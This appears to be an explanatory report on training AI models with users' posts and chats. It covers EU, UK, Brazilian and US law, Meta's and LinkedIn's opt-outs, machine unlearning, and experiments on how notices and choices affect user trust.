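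The EDPB says that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean users can reasonably expect it, even if the company has met all its legal duties to inform them. It suggests going further with email campaigns, media advertising or a gap between collecting the data and using it, so that people have time to object.

Article 21 gives people the right to object when a company uses their data under legitimate interest, but they must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. An unconditional opt-out before training starts is more generous, and the EDPB lists it among the safeguards that can help a company's interests outweigh those of the people whose data it uses.

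To train on posts that reveal someone's health, religion, politics or sex life, a company also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent, or the person having manifestly made the information public herself. The second exception may apply if a woman posts about her own diabetes, but not if her sister posts about it.

### Meta in Europe

Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission in March 2024 that it wanted to train its language model on the posts of adult users in Europe. The Irish regulator takes the lead on Meta because its EU headquarters are in Dublin. Meta planned to start on 26 June 2024 and to rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. On 6 June the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and asked the regulators to act urgently. After a meeting with the Irish regulator on 13 June, Meta postponed the training.

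The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for a common European position, because the national regulators had not agreed on one. The resulting opinion, of 17 December 2024, established that legitimate interest could in principle be a legal basis for AI training, but it did not mention Meta's plan or decide whether it was lawful. Meta then submitted a revised plan to the Irish regulator and, after further recommendations, added measures including a right to object and the removal of some identifying details. The Irish regulator did not forbid the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the measures worked.

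In May 2025 the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on user posts. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta started training four days later. In its judgment, which the centre has published, the court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

The judges applied the three-part test and accepted Meta's commercial interest in developing an AI assistant. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta persuaded them that using the posts was necessary because the alternatives it had considered, such as synthetic data generated by software, would not work as well. In balancing Meta's interest against those of users, the judges gave weight to the fact that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, that users could object before training started, and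 that the posts were already public. They reasoned that if the model later reproduced a post, it would reveal something anyone could already have read.

The court's treatment of users' expectations is less persuasive. It held that users could expect AI training on anything they posted from 26 June 2024, when Meta's revised privacy policy took effect. But Meta had by then postponed the training indefinitely. According to Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), the policy linked only to a form for objecting to the use of data from other websites, not to one for users' own posts. Someone who posted a picture that July might have heard that Meta wanted to train on it, but she did not know when it would. The court could not rely on this expectation for older posts, yet it rejected the application in full.

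The consumer centre had also argued that Meta was breaking the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large platforms, by combining data from Facebook and Instagram. The court disagreed because Meta was putting posts into one unstructured dataset and not linking a particular person's two accounts. The judges acknowledged that some German legal scholars read the law differently, but the court could not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice in urgent proceedings.

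Lawyers who advise companies welcomed the ruling, and the law firm Freshfields (2025) called it convincing. But the court had examined the case only summarily, as urgent proceedings allow, and the application concerned users' posts, not their conversations with Meta's AI. heise online's *Urgent decision* reported that the judgment was final but that the parties could still bring full proceedings. Hamburg's data protection commissioner told the court that he considered training on posts made after mid-2024 legally possible, which left his view of older posts open.

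Opponents have also sought injunctions in other courts. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein refused one to SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because it saw no urgency, and a case in Norway followed in 2026. By September 2025 LinkedIn, like Meta, was relying on legitimate interest with an opt-out, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) reported.

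Opponents can take some encouragement from the General Court's advertising judgment of December 2026. After regulators rejected the contract argument for targeted advertising, Meta relied on legitimate interest, which the court also rejected. It found that Meta had not shown that less intrusive means were unavailable, and that users could not reasonably have expected the processing without their consent. The judgment does not decide whether legitimate interest covers AI training. Targeted advertising profiles each person using behaviour that is often unpublished, while the Cologne case concerned public posts that Meta pooled. Still, the General Court expected Meta to prove necessity, and a court hearing an AI case in full could ask for more evidence than the Cologne judges had time to examine.

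### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to reduce the legal uncertainty by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would add Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

EU governments first resisted the clause. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft of 15 April 2026 explicitly rejected it. On 21 October, the Council of the EU, in which the governments vote, agreed a negotiating position that accepted a version of the clause, now called Article 88bis (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

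In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the new article "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail. It says the article would cover posts from decades ago and people who have never been customers of an AI company. Cornelißen (2026) reads the article more narrowly in *Daten-Omnibus*. He notes that companies already rely on legitimate interest for training and says the article would confirm that they may. They would still have to weigh their interest against users' rights, and users could still object.

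Cornelißen's reading fits the text better, because the article refers back to the existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the balancing test. But noyb has a point about the safeguards. The right to object would apply with or without the new article, so repeating it adds no protection. Companies would also find it easier to defend AI training in court if the GDPR named it as something legitimate interest can cover.

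The Council did add limits for sensitive information such as health data. Companies could not deliberately collect it for training. If they found some that had entered a dataset incidentally, they would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The Council also rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, which the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor had both opposed, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

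*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany among the position's supporters. The German objections Rudl describes were about cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote doesn't show that Germany opposes AI training on posts.

As of December 2026, the article is not law. The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position, which observers expect in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in October (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Parliament, Council and Commission must then negotiate a common text. Until they do, companies that train on Europeans' posts have to pass the existing three-part test.

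### Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States

Brazil acted more forcefully than the EU, but only for two months. On 2 July 2024 its data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using personal data for AI training or pay 50,000 reais a day. The ANPD doubted that legitimate interest covered the practice and criticised Meta for giving users too little information, making it hard to object and failing to protect children. The daily fine was about $9,000, which Meta earned roughly every two seconds in 2023, so the order mattered far more than the penalty. Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil that month.

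The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and exclude the data of under-18s for the time being. The regulator did not require Meta to ask for consent, so Brazilians ended up with much the same arrangement as Europeans, an opt-out with better notice.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the test for legitimate interest. Meta paused in June 2024 at the request of the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). When Meta resumed that September with a simpler objection form and a longer period for objections, the ICO let it go ahead but stressed that it had not approved the training. Meta remained responsible for showing that it complied with the law. This approach lets companies move quickly but leaves users without a ruling on whether the training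 is lawful. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, for which companies can skip the balancing test. The list includes preventing crime and responding to emergencies, but not AI training.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company there generally needs no legal basis to process personal data. The main federal rule is the ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The legal question is therefore more whether the company misled users about AI training than whether they agreed to it.

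In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to permit new uses of data could break this rule, particularly if the change applied to data they already held. It cited its case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, then revised its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under that promise. In a 2004 settlement with the FTC, the company gave up the $4,608 it had made and agreed not to apply such changes to previously collected data without people's consent.

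That case depended on a broken promise. A platform that told users in 2012 it would only display their photos would have a weak defence if it trained on them now. Most platforms took a broad licence from the start, which gives them a much better defence, even if none of their users foresaw chatbots.

Contract law gives users a little more protection. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website, since he had no reason to keep checking it. A platform can largely avoid this problem by notifying users with a banner or an email. State privacy laws also offer limited protection for public posts. California's law, which is among the strictest, excludes information that a company reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public.

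## How opt-outs work and what they leave in

To keep her posts out of a model, a user has to learn about the training, find the opt-out and complete it. The company then has to honour her refusal, and her posts have to stay out of the models it trains later. The process fails for some people at every stage, and the company can train on their posts.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform's 1,000 users resemble the Germans in noyb's survey, in which 73% knew about Meta's training and 66% did not want it. Then 730 users know, and about 482 of them object if people who know are as likely to object as people who don't. Nobody outside the companies knows how many objectors finish the form, so the completion rates in this table are assumptions.

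| Assumed share of informed objectors who finish the form | People who opt out | People whose data stays in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 952 |
| 50% | 241 | 759 |
| 100% | 482 | 518 |

If 10% of informed objectors finish the form, only 48 people opt out, and 612 of the 952 who stay in would rather not be there. The platform could truthfully announce that fewer than 5% of its users had opted out, but that would not mean the rest were content. Even if every informed objector finished the form, the platform would still train on the posts of about 178 people who would object if they knew.

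No major platform appears to have published its actual opt-out rate. Meta said in April 2025 that it would honour every objection, including those already received, but it did not say how many there were. NHS England publishes figures for a different opt-out, which lets patients stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning. About 5% of patients have used it, which is close to the 10% row, though patients may object less to medical research than Instagram users do to training a chatbot.

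### Finding and finishing the form

People may not read the notices they are sent. According to Data Phoenix, Meta said it had sent more than two billion notifications and emails about its 2024 plan for Europe. When Meta tried again in 2025, most users in the noyb survey did not remember reading its notices.

People who hear about the training then have to find the opt-out setting. Surfshark, which sells privacy software and benefits if opting out looks difficult, counted the clicks, toggles and entries of personal information needed to opt out in each mobile app. Opting out took three to five actions on X, LinkedIn, Snapchat and Pinterest, eight on Facebook and Instagram, and 19 on TikTok.

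According to PPC Land, TikTok users opt out through a form, which they reach from their profile through a menu, the settings and a privacy centre. They select their country, confirm their username, choose a legal basis for their objection and write a justification. Someone who has never heard of Article 21 of the GDPR could easily give up at that point.

Click counts depend on where the user starts. Meta claimed in 2024 that its form was three clicks away, which may be true for someone who follows the link in a notification. *How to Disable AI Scraping on Google, Meta, X (Twitter), and LinkedIn*, by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, lists a longer route that takes five clicks from the settings menu to the form. The user then has to fill in and submit the form, which brings the total closer to Surfshark's count.

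Meta's form is easier to complete than TikTok's because users don't have to give reasons for objecting. The Hamburg regulator (HmbBfDI) explains this in its user guidance, *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), and adds that people with several accounts must object separately for each unless they have linked them in Meta's Accounts Centre.

Meta has no equivalent form for public posts in the United States. In October 2026, Cole tested whether an American could reach the form through a VPN, software that makes a connection appear to come from another country. When she connected through London, her privacy settings showed an option to object to the use of her information for Meta AI. Selecting it opened a page that read, "This form is only available to people in certain regions." The same thing happened when she connected through Belgium. Two Instagram users who posted walkthroughs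 for people in the UK and EU had received emails approving their objections.

Cole suspected that the options Meta offers depend on where a person created their account, and asked the company to clarify. One journalist's experience isn't enough to establish Meta's rule, but Americans evidently can't rely on a VPN to get the options Europeans have.

Even a control that is easy to reach may be hard to understand. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) audited 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. They found a documented default for only 40% of settings and actions, and for only 19% of opt-outs that users make by sending the company a request. The audit didn't cover social networks, but the problem is the same there. Users who don't know a setting's default can't tell whether they need to change it.

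### Whether the refusal holds

An objection to Meta takes effect once the user receives a confirmation in the app or by email, according to HmbBfDI. After that, she has to trust Meta to honor it. A model rarely reproduces a post that appeared only once in its training data, so her post is a small privacy risk, but she also can't check whether it was used by asking the model for her caption. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that opt-outs need transparency rules to be effective, and that they will remain hard to enforce while AI developers control how opt-outs work.

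Some opt-outs have exceptions that users could easily miss. Google's Gemini chatbot has a setting called Keep Activity. Kochar and colleagues found that if users turn it off and later submit feedback, they also give Google the last 24 hours of their chats, which it may use to improve Gemini. Only 6 of the 30 products the researchers audited let users refuse human review of their data.

Users also complain that settings don't stay where they left them. In some of the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected, people said that updates had reset their choices. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) reports similar complaints in posts from a large ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and July 2024. One user pointed out that OpenAI had renamed the training switch, so the online guides to opting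 out no longer matched the screen. Another said a policy update had switched a refusal back to "yes".

Ali and colleagues compared users' complaints with company documents and other evidence. They confirmed that OpenAI had once made users allow training in order to keep their chat history, and had since separated the two settings. Some users suspected that OpenAI withheld features from people who opted out, but the researchers found no difference between accounts with training on and off. They gave no verdict on the user's report that the switch had gone back to "yes", and the user may have been mistaken about the earlier choice.

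A company's licence can also conflict with its opt-out. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the policies of six apps that offer romantic AI companions, three Western and three Chinese. Only three let users refuse training. Grok's companion, Ani, has a switch, Zhumengdao requires users to contact the company, and Maoxiang offers both. The researchers argue that perpetual licences over what users type "nullify" these opt-outs.

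The claim that a perpetual licence nullifies an opt-out goes too far. The perpetual licence quoted to support it is Replika's, and Replika has no opt-out. A company that does offer an opt-out has promised not to train on the text of users who choose it, even if its licence permits training. But the company can withdraw that promise more easily than a user can withdraw a perpetual licence. If it removed the opt-out next year, the licence would still cover the user's old conversations.

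### What a refusal does not reach

Meta began training on Europeans' posts on 27 May 2025, and an objection affects only the training that comes after it. An objection made that September therefore did not affect the first three months of training. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) says that training data becomes an irrevocable part of a model and that nobody can remove its influence with current technology.

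This may matter less over time for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, because the company will eventually replace the model and can train the new one without her posts. But some of their influence could carry over if the company builds the new model from the old one or trains it on the old one's output. Meta has also released versions of its Llama model for anyone to download, and it can't recall the downloaded copies.

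Opting out on one platform doesn't bind other companies. An AI company that licensed the platform's archive before the user opted out already has a copy, as does anyone who scraped the user's posts. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* makes the same point about copyrighted works, whose owners can't opt out every copy on the internet or refuse every AI system separately.

Users also can't control other people's posts. If the photographer's sister posts a picture of her, Meta's use of it depends on whether the sister has objected. HmbBfDI suggests asking the sister to object or requesting that the picture be taken down. LinkedIn offers slightly more control. According to the security company Malwarebytes' *LinkedIn will use your data to train its AI* (2025), people without an account can object if a member has shared their personal data on the site.

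Meta has a separate form for people who object to its use of information from other websites or companies, whether or not they have an account. This form is much harder to use because, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe*, people must supply the prompts that made Meta's AI produce their personal information, along with screenshots of the answers. They can therefore object only after the AI has revealed their information, and most people whose data Meta used will never have such a screenshot.

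An objection to training on posts also does not cover conversations with Meta AI. The Hamburg regulator said in 2025 that Meta trained on these conversations and offered no way to object.

### Machine unlearning

Researchers have tried to apply opt-outs to models that are already trained through machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data without otherwise damaging the model. The surest method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, but training a large model costs too much to repeat each time someone objects. Most research therefore looks for a cheaper way to get nearly the same result.

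Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual definition of successful unlearning. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Researchers therefore compare the range of models that unlearning and retraining could each produce. For any group of possible models, the probability that retraining produces one of them must be at most e^ε times the probability that unlearning does, plus a small allowance δ, and the same must hold with the two methods swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the methods are statistically indistinguishable. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.11.

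One approach is to run part of the training in reverse. A method called gradient ascent adjusts the model's numbers to make a passage less likely instead of more likely. This can damage the model's other abilities, so developers have to balance several aims. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that most such methods try to make small as:

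J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γΩ

L_f falls as the model forgets the chosen data, and L_r is low if the model still performs well on the data it should keep. Ω measures how far the model has moved from the original. The weights λ_f, λ_r and γ determine how much each term counts. Too much weight on forgetting can make the model worse at unrelated tasks, while too little can mean it retains what it learned from the posts.

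Attempts to make models forget training data have had mixed results. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, described an attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, but *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) notes that later researchers found traces of them. A test called TOFU makes such failures easier to measure. Researchers teach a model facts about invented authors, try to remove some of those facts, and compare the result with a model that never saw the facts they tried to remove. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

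Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to August 2026, warn against confusing removal with suppression. A model that refuses to give the photographer's address may still contain it, and a differently worded question might reveal it. A chatbot may also keep the address outside the model, such as in a search index or in its memory of earlier conversations, and a later update could put it back. They conclude that tests on models alone don't establish that the information is gone from the whole system. The Hamburg regulator's statement therefore still fairly describes an ordinary user's situation, although retraining would work if a company were willing to pay for it.

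Even perfect removal might disappoint the person who asked for it. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining", which removes the effect of particular examples, from "unlearning", which removes a whole concept. After untraining on the heron caption, a model could still predict "shop" after "chip", because many other people have written about chip shops.

Their memorisation score is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on data that includes it, minus the probability when that example is left out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes the heron caption correctly 62% of the time after training on it and 61% without it. The score is 0.01, so removing the caption changes almost nothing. For a phone number that appears nowhere else, the figures might be 40% and 0%, and removal would make a real difference.

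It is harder for an illustrator to stop a model from imitating her, because the model would have to unlearn her style, including what it learned from her admirers' pictures. An opt-out for her own account doesn't cover those pictures.

### How LinkedIn and Anthropic set their defaults

Because a company can't easily undo training, users need to hear about it before it starts. In September 2024, the news site 404 Media revealed that LinkedIn had begun training on US users' posts by default without telling them (Brice, 2024, *LinkedIn, Facebook, and Instagram are hoovering up your data*). Users who opted out that day were too late to prevent any training LinkedIn had already done.

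Europeans had more warning. *LinkedIn to expand AI training to EU and UK* (Tar, 2025) reports that after regulators objected, LinkedIn promised to exclude users in the EU, the UK and Switzerland from AI training "until further notice". It then spent nearly a year in talks with regulators, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users' Data* (2025). On 17 September 2025, LinkedIn changed its terms to include users in those places, Canada and Hong Kong from 3 November.

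The default was still on, but this time LinkedIn emailed users beforehand (Windows Latest, 2025), and they had more than six weeks to refuse. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a reminder, *LinkedIn Will Commence Using Users’ Personal Data for Training Generative AI Models* (PCPD, 2025), on 30 October, when users there had four days left. They had good reason to check the setting, because Malwarebytes reported that the data LinkedIn might share included CVs and answers to screening questions in job applications, as well as posts.

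Anthropic used to train Claude on consumers' conversations only if they turned a setting on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reported that the August 2025 privacy policy let Anthropic train on them unless users turned the setting off. Even if users did so, Anthropic could still process conversations that it had flagged for a safety review or that users had submitted as feedback.

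Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the change as giving users a choice. Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window and, after 8 October 2025, had to make a selection to continue using Claude. This informed people better than LinkedIn's email, which they could ignore. Anthropic kept new or resumed chats for five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they didn't. It said it would not use deleted conversations for future training.

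The change did not apply to Anthropic's commercial customers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot developers' policies, criticises this kind of two-tier system, which excludes businesses' data from training by default but not the public's.

An experiment on organ donation suggests how much a default can matter. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The forced choice gave a result close to the opt-out because most people seem to have favoured donation once they had to think about it. Most people in the noyb survey opposed AI training, so a forced choice about that might give a result closer to the opt-in, provided that the company had not already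 set the switch to "on".

The 1,000 imaginary users give a rough idea of how large the gap between opt-in and opt-out rules could be. In the same survey, 7% wanted Meta to train on their data, which would be about 51 of the 730 who know about the training. If 10% to 50% of those 51 completed an opt-in form, the platform could train on the data of 5 to 26 people, compared with 759 to 952 under an opt-out rule. The real gap would probably be smaller, because some indifferent users might agree if asked. A platform that needed people to opt in would also have good reason to advertise the choice and keep the form short, whereas under an opt-out rule it gains when people give up partway through the form.

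## Experiments on whether notices and choices raise trust

Experiments can test whether users trust a platform more when it tells them about AI training in advance and lets them refuse. Experimenters randomly assign who sees a notice and who gets a choice. If the groups are large enough, any later difference in trust between them most likely comes from the notice or the choice. A survey can't establish this, because people who read notices and change their settings probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

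It helps to test notices and choices separately, since a company can announce a practice without letting anyone refuse it. Some experimenters measure stated trust, while others measure willingness to share as a sign of trust.

### Whether information raises trust

Two experiments on personal AI systems seem to contradict each other. In the first, reported in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025), 240 people were shown a fictional app, SleepOptima, that would give them advice based on information about their health and habits. One group read that a human expert would process the data. Another read about an AI whose reasoning people can follow, with a picture of a decision tree, and a third read about an AI whose reasoning people can't follow, with a picture of a neural network. The researchers registered their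 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

Participants rated their willingness to share 14 pieces of information, on topics from demographics to sexual activity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.85 for the human expert, 5.82 for the transparent AI and 6.02 for the opaque AI, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Participants did notice the difference in transparency, which they rated at 5.19 for the transparent AI and 3.92 for the opaque one. The results are compatible with transparency doing anything from lowering willingness by half a point to raising it by a tenth of a point, so a large benefit is unlikely.

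Transparency seemed to help among people who trusted AI. Each extra point of trust went with 0.45 more points of willingness to share with the transparent AI, compared with 0.20 for the opaque one. On these figures, people were more willing to share with the transparent AI only if their trust in AI was at least 0.6 points above average.

Rosenberger and colleagues infer that trust makes transparency more effective, but their evidence is fairly weak. They measured trust only after people had read about the app, so a description that people liked could have raised both their trust and their willingness to share. The gap between the two slopes is also small enough, at 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.14, that it could be due to chance.

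In a later study by the same team, *Understanding Data-Sharing with AI Systems*, Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2026) report that participants in all three groups shared a lot, often contradicting their stated willingness. The researchers attribute this to quick, intuitive decisions. Participants were also paid to complete the survey, and the app was fictional, so they may have had a reason to answer and little reason to worry.

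The second experiment was more encouraging. *Building Trust in AI Systems* (Mihale-Wilson, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 151 people and a working AI system for personal use. People who were told what data the system collected and how it processed it were more willing to share their data, even when it was rather sensitive. A long privacy policy seemed to work as well as a shorter, more accessible notice.

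The two studies may disagree partly by chance, because both samples were small. The setting could also matter, since someone trying a working assistant has more to gain from sharing than someone reading about an imaginary app. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because both teams measured willingness to share.

However, the results most likely differ because the two teams meant different things by transparency. Everyone in the sleep-app experiment read an explanation of how the app would process their data, and the two AI versions differed in whether a person could follow the AI's reasoning. Mihale-Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of giving people any information about data handling. Both results could therefore be right. People may feel reassured when a company explains what it does with their data, but not care whether they can follow its AI's reasoning.

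A notice about AI training is closer to the information in the field experiment. But the long policy worked as well as the short one, which is odd given how little time people spend reading such documents. Perhaps the existence of a policy reassures people, whatever it contains. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. If the researchers divided 151 people equally between a long notice, a short notice and none, each group had about 50 people, and the researchers could have missed all but a fairly large effect.

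In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho asked participants to judge descriptions of AI companies that varied in five ways, including reliability and data quality. Transparency and benevolence affected trust the most. But it is easy to approve of openness in the abstract. Users who read a real training notice also learn that their posts are used to train AI, which many of them dislike, and this may lower trust more than the openness raises it.

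### Ofcom's trial of messages and choices

The largest of these experiments tested information and choice together. *Improving users' understanding of where and how their data is used* (Ofcom, 2024) describes this trial, which the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, ran for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The 7,008 UK adults in the final sample signed up to a mock social media platform, gave their date of birth, gender and region, scrolled through a feed of 20 posts and answered questions about the experience.

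The control group saw an ordinary sign-up page with a link to the privacy policy, which only 1.3% opened. The other four groups saw a message on the page itself. Two of them saw a general message that WeConnect would use the data to "optimise your experience" and might share it with commercial partners. The other two saw a specific message about how WeConnect would use their own age, gender and region.

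For each message, one group also got to choose whether to share each piece of data with the platform alone or with the platform and its partners. They could also withhold their gender and region, but not their age.

| Group | Correct answers about data use | Felt in control | Trusted WeConnect with their data | Finished the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 73.4% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 77% |
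| General message | 74.7% | 57.7% | 60.2% | 77% |
| Specific message | 74.6% | 57.4% | 60.9% | 77% |
| General message and choice | 78.2% | 70.2% | 59.5% | 71% |
| Specific message and choice | 77.6% | 69.8% | 60.5% | 71% |

The messages slightly improved people's understanding and had almost no other effect. The choice raised the share of people who felt in control by about 15 percentage points, but it didn't make them trust WeConnect more. In every group, about 60% agreed that WeConnect would use their data with their best interests in mind. With around 1,400 people in each group, the trial could have missed a change in trust of two or three points, but not one of about 15.

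The choice may have reduced trust slightly. For every 100 people who reached the mock platform, six fewer finished the experiment when given a choice, and those who left never answered the trust question. If all six distrusted WeConnect, the true figure for the choice groups would be about 55%. But they may equally have left because the form was tedious. The median time on the data page was 46 or 47 seconds with a choice and 26 seconds in the control group.

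People can feel more in control without becoming more trusting. A user can set a switch to "platform only," but she still relies on the company to respect it. The same is true of an opt-out from AI training, since users can't check whether the company honors it.

Unlike real platforms, WeConnect also had no history that could make people distrust it. Only 12% of people in the Canadian survey trusted social media companies with their personal information. The questions and countries differ, but the gap between that figure and trust in WeConnect is large enough to suggest that people trusted a new, imaginary company more readily than a real one. Users who already distrust Meta might react differently to the same message or choice.

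Only about a quarter of the people given the choice let WeConnect pass their gender or region to commercial partners, while about 60% shared these with the platform alone. Without the choice, everyone who completed the form agreed to both. Of the 462 people who withheld their gender or region, 53% said they did so because they valued their privacy, and 13% because they didn't trust WeConnect.

Ofcom also highlights that 84% of people who saw the specific message and had a choice changed who could receive their region after the message appeared. However, their final choices did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the general message, so the specific message seems to have made little difference to what the company would have received.

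### Consent to later uses of chatbot data

Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg of Clemson University studied a question closer to AI training in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*. They asked 157 American adults to imagine being invited to studies in which they would talk to a chatbot. Each person judged 12 invitations out of 864 possible versions. The invitations varied in seven ways, including the topic, how long the researchers would keep the data, whether they would anonymise it and whether they might use it to improve the chatbot.

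The invitations also offered four arrangements for later uses of the data. The researchers would ask for no further consent, tell participants about new uses, tell them and let them opt out, or tell them and use the data only if they opted in. On average, participants were willing to join 61% of the studies.

The 157 participants were less willing to take part, and trusted the researchers less, if nobody would contact them again. The other three arrangements did not differ significantly from one another, so most of the benefit may have come from the promise to keep people informed rather than from the choice. That would suit a platform that wants to send notices without offering an opt-out, but the sample is small for detecting differences between three fairly similar arrangements.

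The results also varied with how the data would be handled. When the data would carry people's names and help improve the chatbot's general accuracy, participants felt more comfortable and trusting with an opt-in than with notification alone. When the researchers would fully anonymise the data, the consent arrangement made little difference. Social media posts usually appear under a name or username, so the first case is more relevant to them. However, Alzughbi and colleagues tested many combinations of features, so some of these narrower results may be due to chance.

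More surprisingly, people were more willing to take part if the researchers might use their data to train the chatbot to tailor its answers to their needs than if there would be no training. Training to improve general accuracy had no significant effect on willingness, although people considered those studies more useful and more appropriate. Neither kind of training significantly changed how much they trusted the researchers.

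This doesn't show that social media users would welcome training, because the participants were considering a study they could decline without losing anything, and tailored answers would have benefited them directly. The wording may also have mattered. In the version without training, people read that the researchers would not use their data to improve the AI but could still reuse it for other purposes, which sounds like reuse with no benefit in return. The preference for training appeared mainly when the researchers would also keep the data indefinitely and share it with outside partners.

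Anonymity mattered far more than consent or training. The test statistic, which indicates how clearly an effect stands out from chance, was 270 for anonymisation, 19 for consent and 7 for training. One participant said they joined if their data was fully anonymous. A platform that wants to reassure people might do better to remove names from its training data, and explain how, than to redesign its consent form. It would have to anonymise the data well, since models can now often identify who wrote pseudonymous posts.

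### The control paradox

Giving people more control can also lead them to take more risks. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2010) tested this in *Misplaced Confidences* with three online surveys of students at a North American university. They varied the students' control over the publication of their personal information, but not over who could then see it or how those people could use it.

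Students with more control over publication were more willing to reveal sensitive information, even when strangers were at least as likely to see it, while those with less control became more reluctant, even when strangers were less likely to see it. The researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon (2012), called this a "paradox of control". In the published version of the paper, Brandimarte and colleagues warn that technologies designed to protect people can therefore expose them to greater risks.

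A likely explanation is that people judge the risk by the step they can see. A person makes the decision to publish herself, at a definite moment, but other people read and reuse the information later without her noticing, so she may give those steps too little weight.

In Ofcom's trial, people with a choice shared less with WeConnect's partners, which seems to contradict the control paradox. However, their choice covered who would receive the data, which was what many participants objected to, while the students controlled only publication. More control may therefore help people protect themselves when it covers the main risk, but give them false confidence when it covers something else.

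An opt-out from AI training could have either effect. Suppose the heron photographer opts out on Instagram, feels safer and begins to post pictures of her street. Meta should leave the new pictures out of its training data, but strangers could still use them to work out where she lives, so she would be easier to find than before she opted out. This is a prediction from the control paradox, since the student surveys were about publishing personal information, not AI training.

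The paradox is also a reason not to treat higher trust as a success in itself. A notice that makes people more trusting is helpful only if the company deserves the trust. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, concludes that people may avoid useful AI because they find it opaque or distrust the institution behind it, but may also disclose too much.

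### Why people may trust a company less when it uses AI

Some distrust may arise before a company says anything about training. *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust* (Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli, 2024) reports nine experiments and two pilot studies with 2,887 people in total. In most of them, participants imagined giving personal information to either an AI or a human representative, then rated their trust in the company on a seven-point scale.

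Participants consistently trusted a company less if they had dealt with an AI representative instead of a human. In one experiment, 188 people imagined telling their bank about their savings. Average trust was 5.07 with an AI representative and 5.60 with a human. In another, 301 people imagined giving their contact details to a new brand, and average trust was 4.04 with the AI and 4.54 with the human.

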